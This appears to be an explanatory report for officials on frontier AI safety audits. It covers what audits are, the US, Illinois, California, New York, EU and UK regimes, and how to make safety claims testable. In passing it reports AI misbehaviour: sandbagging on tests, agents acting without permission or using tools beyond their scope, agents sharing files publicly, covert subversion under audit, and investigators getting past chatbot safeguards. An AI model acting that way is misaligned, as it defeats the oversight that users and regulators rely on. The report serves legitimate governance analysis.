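# Safety audits that frontier AI developers present to governments: contents, evidence and limits

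## What a safety audit is and why officials ask for one

In a safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a qualified party independent of the developer checks the developer's safety claims against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. Governments have begun to want such audits from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Officials are usually given an audit document when a developer tells them that a new model is safe and they cannot check the claim themselves. More such documents are coming in the United States, where six companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

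At the start of 2026, developers ran safety tests and published reports on many of them, but no authority held them to a common standard. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that governments "simply have to trust" what the companies say about the results. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before he co-founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits, told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules." The accord left much of that arrangement in place at the federal level, and Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

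Officials also lack clear standards and qualified staff. A former White House staffer wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026 that the US administration was restricting new models without knowing what standard would satisfy it, and that nobody the writer knew there had any experience of frontier AI. The essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's view, which suggests that the writer has a stake in the matter. But two months later, De Mooy (2026) similarly found in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that federal review of unreleased models appeared to have no published criteria or fixed timelines. Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

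Some governments have their own testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It also notes that outside testers still depend on developers' goodwill for access.

### The basic terms

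Brundage and colleagues supply much of the vocabulary. An *evaluation* is any measurement of what a model or its developer does, whoever carries it out. In one evaluation, AISI's testers found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber-security tasks about half the time, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* in December 2025. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking whether one specific claim is true, as when an inspector compares the computing power a developer says it used for training with the developer's own logs.

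In an *audit*, a qualified party independent of the developer uses non-public information to check stated claims systematically against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusion.

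A *criterion* is the rule or threshold against which an auditor judges a claim, and it matters as much as the checking. If a model completes half of a set of cyber tasks, an auditor cannot judge whether the model is safe until someone has set the score that would be a concern. De Mooy gives the example of US export-control officials, who have for decades published bit lengths for encryption so that companies can work out their obligations.

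AI developers write many of the audit criteria themselves. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind issued the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. A developer might set one at the point where a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and promise tighter security before it lets anyone use such a model. An auditor who applies only the company's framework can establish whether the company kept its promises, but not whether they were good enough, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the law and the industry's best practice too.

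The remaining terms describe what an auditor is likely to find at a developer. A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks or detects misuse, such as a filter that stops a dangerous answer before the user sees it. A *system card* is the developer's own report on a model's tests and risks, which it publishes with the model. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 is an early example. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company, including before or without public release, such as when engineers have an unreleased model write their code. Because the system card comes out with the model, a company may have relied on the model internally before outsiders could read about its risks.

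### Why publication alone does not close the gap

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers should publish more, but that publication alone cannot give outsiders good grounds for trust. Published test results rarely include the precise conditions of the test. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a result would hold in ordinary use, or whether the company softened or left out findings it disliked. At the end of 2025, some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them, which made it hard to follow up with questions.

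Some of the missing detail should remain withheld. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to work towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because the analysis could help that person. A full description of a safeguard would likewise help anyone trying to defeat it. Trade secrets are a harder case, since a company can call almost anything a secret.

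Even if developers disclosed everything, most readers would lack the skill to use it. Brundage and colleagues expect systems in which several models work on a problem together, so that the final answer reveals little about how they reached it. They also expect models that underperform on tests for strategic reasons. Someone who knows what such behaviour looks like has to read the logs. The public may also be unable to try the most worrying system, because a developer can keep it for internal use or offer it with fewer safeguards only to chosen customers.

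An auditor avoids these difficulties by reading confidential material and publishing only conclusions. Companies already open their records to financial auditors and prospective buyers on such terms. Brundage gives an example from AI testing in *The Launch of AVERI*. His colleague Sean McGregor has released BenchRisk, a tool that rates the quality of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models. An auditor with access to a company's private benchmarks could apply the tool to them and vouch for their quality without revealing the company's data. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one.

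The argument comes partly from people who would benefit if it succeeded. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out outside assessments and would get more work if there were more audits. The argument also justifies less secrecy than some officials practise. De Mooy points out that a government can classify its test methods and still publish the threshold that triggers a review. The threshold generally doesn't need the protection that the details of an attack do.

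### The risks an audit should cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, in which malicious people use a model to do harm or to do it on a larger scale, for instance through cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or disinformation.
- Unintended behaviour, in which a system acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user meant, for instance by permanently deleting critical files. The authors put the loss of human control over AI under this heading, though they note that other researchers treat it separately.
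- Failures of information security, meaning theft and tampering. An intruder who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Harmful social effects, which the authors call "emergent social phenomena" and which arise from the way people and AI systems interact. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one example, and a chatbot's part in a user's self-harm is another.

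To test the list, the authors checked it against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The four kinds covered every case except those that involved no frontier system, such as incidents with self-driving cars, or no very significant harm. This is fair evidence that the list fits harms that have already happened, but much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe that has yet to occur, because the database contains only past incidents. The authors limit the list to harms that an auditor can trace directly to what a company did or failed to do, so they also leave out slow changes to society, such as a general loss of analytical skill as people hand more of their thinking to AI.

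Most laws cover only part of this range. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, covered information security in full, misuse and unintended behaviour in part, and social effects not at all. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covered the first three in full and social effects in part. A developer can therefore comply with both state laws without having any evidence on whether its chatbot harms the people who confide in it.

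### What people call an audit

Officials will meet the word "audit" on documents of very different origin.

- A system card. The developer's own staff write it, though they may include summaries of outside tests.
- An outside tester's report. An organisation that the developer has let in writes it. OpenAI has signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, their staff may see source code, training data and versions of models that OpenAI has not released.
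- A compliance audit. An external auditor writes it after checking the company against a law, a standard or the company's own safety framework. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could take up AI audits, or that start-ups might.
- A government test report. Public employees write it, as AISI's staff did with their *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.
- Briefing slides. The developer's staff write them for the meeting itself, usually by condensing one or more of the other documents.

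The term "audit" is used loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguished outside assessments from audits and regulatory compliance checks when it described its member firms' practices. Journalists draw the line less strictly. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* uses "audit" for a set of covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency of the US Congress. GAO's investigators were independent of the developers, but because they worked covertly, they did not have the developers' internal records, which an audit in the strict sense would need.

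### Three questions to bring to the document

Whatever a document is called, a reader should ask exactly what the claim is, who checked it, and what would have shown it false. In the GAO report, for example, investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained from each, in less than 12 hours of testing, information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO acknowledged that its tests were a snapshot, that there were too few for statistically significant results, and that they could not be used to rank the four products. The claim is therefore only that skilled investigators could defeat each product's safeguards at that time.

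GAO's own investigators did the checking, using research, surveillance and consultations with experts to confirm as much of the resulting plans as they safely could. They withheld their methods, so an outsider cannot repeat the work from the report. The tests could have disproved the statement about all four chatbots, which would have been false if even one chatbot's safeguards had held throughout.

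Many statements about safety cannot be contradicted by any test of the model. One is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which Brundage and colleagues give as an example of a claim too trivial to be worth verifying. "Our model is safe" is hardly better until the developer specifies the use, the misuse it is safe against, and the measure of safety.

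## What governments ask developers to hand over

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted the first such requirement, which takes effect in 2028. Until then, officials will mostly receive the developer's own account of its models. Rules vary by government on who reads that account, who checks it and what happens if it is wrong.

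### Federal review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the resulting threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order also required the same agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" outside government that will receive it early.

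Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) instead describes a month of access before publication, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft. An official who hears that the government had a model "for 30 days before release" should therefore ask which release the developer means.

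Under the order, a developer hands over a model and government staff test it. This check is independent, but the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not provide for a public report. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, because the order expressly creates no power to license models or to clear them before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless expects the voluntary scheme to have mandatory implications, given the institutions that the order sets up around it.

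The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. The administration discussed a framework on 4 August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check a developer's account of the review against the review's terms. De Mooy raised the same problem that month, complaining that criteria and timelines were missing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs an older program that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot block a release, but its agreements give the government test results that the developer did not write. Most of the state laws below do not. The June order gave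 the Commerce Department only a consulting role and left the decision on covered models to the NSA, so an official who wants to know what federal testers found may have to ask both the department and the NSA.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 adds an outside checker, but it also depends on the companies' consent. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, so any dossier from Microsoft would not be submitted under the accord.

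The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describe four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats in particular, and should keep the model from hacking or otherwise entering systems it has no business in.
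- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets faults fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

The outsider judges the company's controls against the company's own intentions. A favourable report would show that the monitoring works, but not whether the company responds to the findings at a sensible point. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company hire a firm that only tests models, which would not be an audit in the strict sense. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

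The signatories promised to meet regularly and write standards together. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn that even this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If the companies don't agree on detailed standards for that reason, each auditor will have to use whatever criteria its client supplies.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates. CNA, quoting the White House, reports that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the external auditor, form the internal team and announce how they will put the internal controls into effect. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

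On this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors may help write the standards they later apply, or they may have little to do until the standards exist. The announced milestones include no date for a first audit report, so in February 2027 an official could reasonably ask a signatory for the auditor's name, the terms of the engagement and the control standards, but should not expect findings.

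The auditor reports to the board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so no government office can use it to demand a copy of the report. The accord says its measures might become law "over time", and Crowell & Moring point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes third-party evaluation.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider its audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The Senate approved the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

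The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment.

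These requirements cover only catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Like the California and New York laws, the Act leaves out harm that a chatbot does to a single user, so the audit need not cover it.

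A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as this report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company also sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The developer writes all of these documents.

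#### What the auditor examines

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains the duties just described. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported actual incidents on time. The auditor will see the company's procedure for handling incidents, because that belongs in the framework, but officials who want to know about late reports have to ask separately.

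The Act also sets no capability thresholds of its own, so a developer that set its thresholds far too high could still receive a clean report.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer chooses the auditor without needing a state office's approval. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that holds shares in its client, but they leave unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract counts as a financial interest. They also set no waiting period before a member of the audit team takes a job with the company.

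The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. To protect secrets, it may restrict note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. These limits make sense for a file on weapons risks, but a developer could also apply them to less sensitive files, and they make it harder for anyone to retrace the auditor's steps later. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run its own tests on the model, so two auditors could meet the same legal duty with very different amounts of evidence.

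#### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase that the Act leaves undefined;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to be responsible and given them enough authority;
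- the names of the people who took part in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that its staff have;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

An official with little time should first read the entries on the method and the information reviewed, because they show whether the auditor observed a control in operation or only read a description of it.

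Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other legal duties. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

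The two state offices may ask for access to the report, but that access is also "with redactions". The audit provisions give them no right to demand an unredacted copy. The Act does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently foresaw that they might obtain one. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

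The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports could appear well after January 2028.

#### What happens on failure

Companies that break the Illinois law face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and departing from the company's own framework. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

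An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but a list of material deviations would give the Attorney General much of what they would need for a lawsuit. The fines are small for the companies concerned: $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the minimum at which the audit duty applies. Such a company may well worry more about publication than about the fine.

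Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives an earlier start date, 1 January 2027, for the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules. From then on, a large developer must file a disclosure statement or risk a $1,000 penalty for each day it fails to. Employees who work on critical safety incidents can report to the state any concerns about catastrophic risk, and their employer may not retaliate.

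The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains no safety information. The emergency management agency will publish a list of companies that have filed. Illinois Senate Republicans describe it as a list of "compliant" developers, which could mislead readers because a company only has to complete a form and pay a fee to be listed.

Illinois may eventually let developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead. The state agency would have to designate that document as equivalent, and the document would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord would probably not qualify as it stands, because it is voluntary and so does not require audits.

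### California and New York

Illinois took much of its law from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments for internal deployment. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

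SB 53 does not require an audit. The transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a developer can comply by reporting that none were. If some were, readers learn this from the developer's summary and may never see what the evaluators wrote.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers must publish their frameworks, file disclosure statements and report safety incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois was the first state to add annual independent audits to these shared duties.

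Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them "substantially harmonized" and in practice a national standard, since the large developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on the documents that developers write themselves, because a developer can write one framework and one system card that satisfy all three laws. The laws differ on audits, however, and a developer that prepares only for California and New York will not have the outside opinion that Illinois requires.

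California has begun to regulate auditors. Its governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also have procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work, have inadequate cybersecurity or lose their independence.

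A designated organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to tell them what it found at any developer. Under the law, publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI system, so a developer whose auditor is designated cannot claim that California has approved its model.

The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. SB 813 defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the client a signed and dated statement that they followed the rules, and anyone can report them for misconduct. They may not seek a job with a client while auditing it, or take on a client if a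 business or employment relationship could reasonably impair their objectivity. These restrictions go further than those in Illinois, which bans only financial interests.

Illinois will require its first audits in the same month that California's criteria for auditors are due, and a year before California's registry has to open. Officials who read the first Illinois reports will therefore have to judge the auditor's competence largely from the information in the report about its staff and methods.

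### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any authority described here. It can demand a developer's safety documents, test the model itself and fine a company that refuses. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", a class that includes the frontier models. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

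Most developers meet the extra duties by following the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it at the time, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model and give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, sets out how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and explains why it judged them acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which few of the American documents call for.

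The developer writes the Model Report, but the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model and to include any available reports from them. A company need not use outside evaluators if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few qualified people work outside the developers, so companies may often claim the second exception, and officials should then ask how the company searched.

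The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national-security law requires them. European officials can therefore read more of the developer's own account than Illinois officials can read of the independent audit. The public sees less, because signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

If the report is not enough, Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request the developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. It may use Article 92 when the documents prove insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act therefore does not provide for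 routine government testing of each new model, and the Commission may never evaluate a model whose Model Report raises no suspicion.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to the model, or answering a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

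### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the most experienced government testers of AI models, but it has no statutory right of access to them. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release, and its staff test the model and write up the results. The developer receives the findings and can act on them. The institute publishes some of its work, such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but no rule requires it to publish a report on each model.

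If a developer refuses, shortens the testing period or provides a weaker version of the model, the institute can complain but cannot impose a penalty. It may also have to wait, since the US government has reportedly asked to test models first. A developer's statement that the institute "tested" its model therefore means little unless readers also know which version the testers had, how long they had it, and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

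### The channels compared

Most of the written material that officials receive through these channels comes from developers. California and New York don't require anyone else to check it. Government testers in Washington and London test models independently, but only those that developers choose to show them. The accord promises an outside auditor but doesn't give officials a right to the auditor's report. Only Illinois will legally require developers both to hire an auditor and to publish the result, and it lets them redact the copy that officials read.

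| Channel | What is due | Who writes it | Independent check | Who receives it | What the public sees | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government testers | Yes, on cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies | Nothing required | No penalty |
| CAISI agreements | Access to the model | CAISI staff | Yes, by agreement | CAISI | No general duty | No penalty |
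| White House accord | Four layers of control; auditor by 31 December 2026 | Internal team and external auditor | Yes, on the company's controls | Board committee | Nothing required | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and annual audit from 2028; transparency reports; summaries on internal deployment | Developer; auditor for the audit report | Yes, on compliance, from 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
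| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal deployment | Developer | None required | Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports, disclosure statement | Developer | None required | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
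| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' applications, registrations and annual reports on methods | Auditor | State reviews the auditor, not the model | Government Operations Agency; legislature for annual reports | Criteria for designation (due 2028) and registry (due 2029) | Auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety and Security Model Report; further documents and model access on request | Developer, with any external evaluators' reports | External evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can test | AI Office | Summary where needed | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
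| UK AI Security Institute | Access to the model | Institute staff | Yes, by agreement | The institute and the developer | Selected findings | No penalty |

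## Turning a statement of safety into claims that can be checked

An auditor cannot test the statement "the model is safe" because, whatever the tests show, the developer can reply that it meant another version, another use or a more serious kind of harm.

To make the statement testable, the developer has to name the system and its version, the use, the harm, the criterion, the period, and the result that would prove the claim false. An invented example might read: "From 1 to 31 March, the filter on version 1.0 of our public chatbot blocked at least 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. A lower rate on requests new to the filter would refute this." This claim is much narrower than "the model is safe", but someone with the right access could check whether it is true.

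Developers often don't say which version of a model a safety claim covers, although the claim can be true of one version and false of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company releases in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An official who tests Fable on those tasks therefore learns little about how Mythos would respond to the same requests.

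Before the tests begin, the developer should also write down what result would refute the claim. Otherwise its staff can see a bad score and decide that the test was unfair.

### The four claims about Model A

Suppose a developer is about to release Model A, which it will sell as a chatbot and as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The developer's staff have used Model A for several months. The developer's dossier makes four claims.

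| Claim about Model A (invented) | Criterion | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It stays below the developer's threshold for help with biological weapons | A score, fixed before testing, at which the safety framework treats a model as able to help an untrained person make a known biological weapon | Tests by specialists with the safeguards switched off; the dated record that fixed the score | A valid test in which the model reaches the score |
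| 2. Its filter blocks at least 99 per cent of prohibited requests | 99 per cent of requests in a written list of prohibited categories, at the settings that users will have | Results on requests new to the filter, including disguised ones; the share of harmless requests it blocks; a log of its settings | A block rate below 99 per cent by more than chance would explain |
| 3. As an agent, it stays within its authorised scope | No action outside the written permissions for each task, which list the files, accounts, tools and websites it may use | Complete logs from tests and internal use, compared with the permissions | One confirmed action outside the permissions |
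| 4. Every internal deployment received the review that the safety framework requires | The framework's rule on reviews, with its deadline and its definition of an internal deployment | A list of deployments drawn from computing records, matched with dated reviews | One deployment with a late review or none |

Claim 1 depends on Model A's score and the threshold it is compared with. A framework may set its threshold in words such as "substantial help", which somebody has to turn into a number. If the developer's staff do so after testing, they can choose a number just above Model A's result. The score also depends on how hard the specialists try to draw out the most the model can do, which testers call *elicitation*. A model that fails a test when they make little effort may pass when they try harder.

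The figure in claim 2 depends on the requests in the test. A filter may catch nearly all crude requests and miss many disguised ones, so a developer could reach 99 per cent by testing mostly crude requests. Even at 99 per cent, if users send Model A 100,000 prohibited requests in a month, 1,000 can get through without breaking the claim. A filter that blocked every request would also meet the claim but make the product useless, so the auditor also needs to know the share of harmless requests it blocks.

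A single counterexample refutes claim 3. A developer that cannot guarantee the claim should state a failure rate instead, so that officials can decide whether to accept it. Developers do find such counterexamples. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model would continue tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays the company's explanation.

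The main difficulty with claim 4 is defining "internal deployment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to externally deployed models, but to internal deployments only "in some cases", which concern the risk that a model gets around oversight. If Model A's developer had a similar rule, claim 4 could be true even if nobody had reviewed most internal uses.

Even if all four claims are true, Model A could still help a criminal break into a hospital's network or make a lonely user dependent on it. Neither harm appears in the dossier. Officials should ask the developer why it chose these four claims, as well as whether they are true.

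A real set of claims shows what happens when some of the details are missing. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, which both call "subversion". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo would assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
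- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much better than "our models are aligned", since each could turn out false. But the list does not name the models or the stages of training. By December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing publicly about which ones the audit covered, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Alex Meinke of Apollo wrote that OpenAI understood the audit to cover only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access. Chen said that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

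Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. But if Apollo sees only one stage of one model's training, it can't confirm that training in general created no incentive to subvert. An honest claim would cover only the stage Apollo examined.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An auditor can check a precise claim correctly and still mislead the reader about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines one part of a developer's operations and draws a conclusion about the whole, and they describe four ways this happens.

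The auditor may examine only the best-behaved system. Developers run many systems at once, including test versions, models adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In 2026, for example, an auditor who looked only at the public version of ChatGPT would have missed failures in a less visible OpenAI model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who were trying out the model saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

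A developer may change a model's configuration after the audit. The model's behaviour in use depends on its filters, its instructions, the tools it can reach and much else that the developer can alter without retraining it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it set the model's cyber filters to leave an unusually wide margin against jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the wider margin as temporary and says the company is working to make the filters block fewer harmless requests. An audit of the filters in the week of release would have measured settings that Anthropic already planned to change.

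A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe in isolation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case in which agents working together shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this, because there would have been no other agent to share files with. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe individual instances and do not show how often such incidents happen. Assessing parts separately can also overstate risk, since strong controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low.

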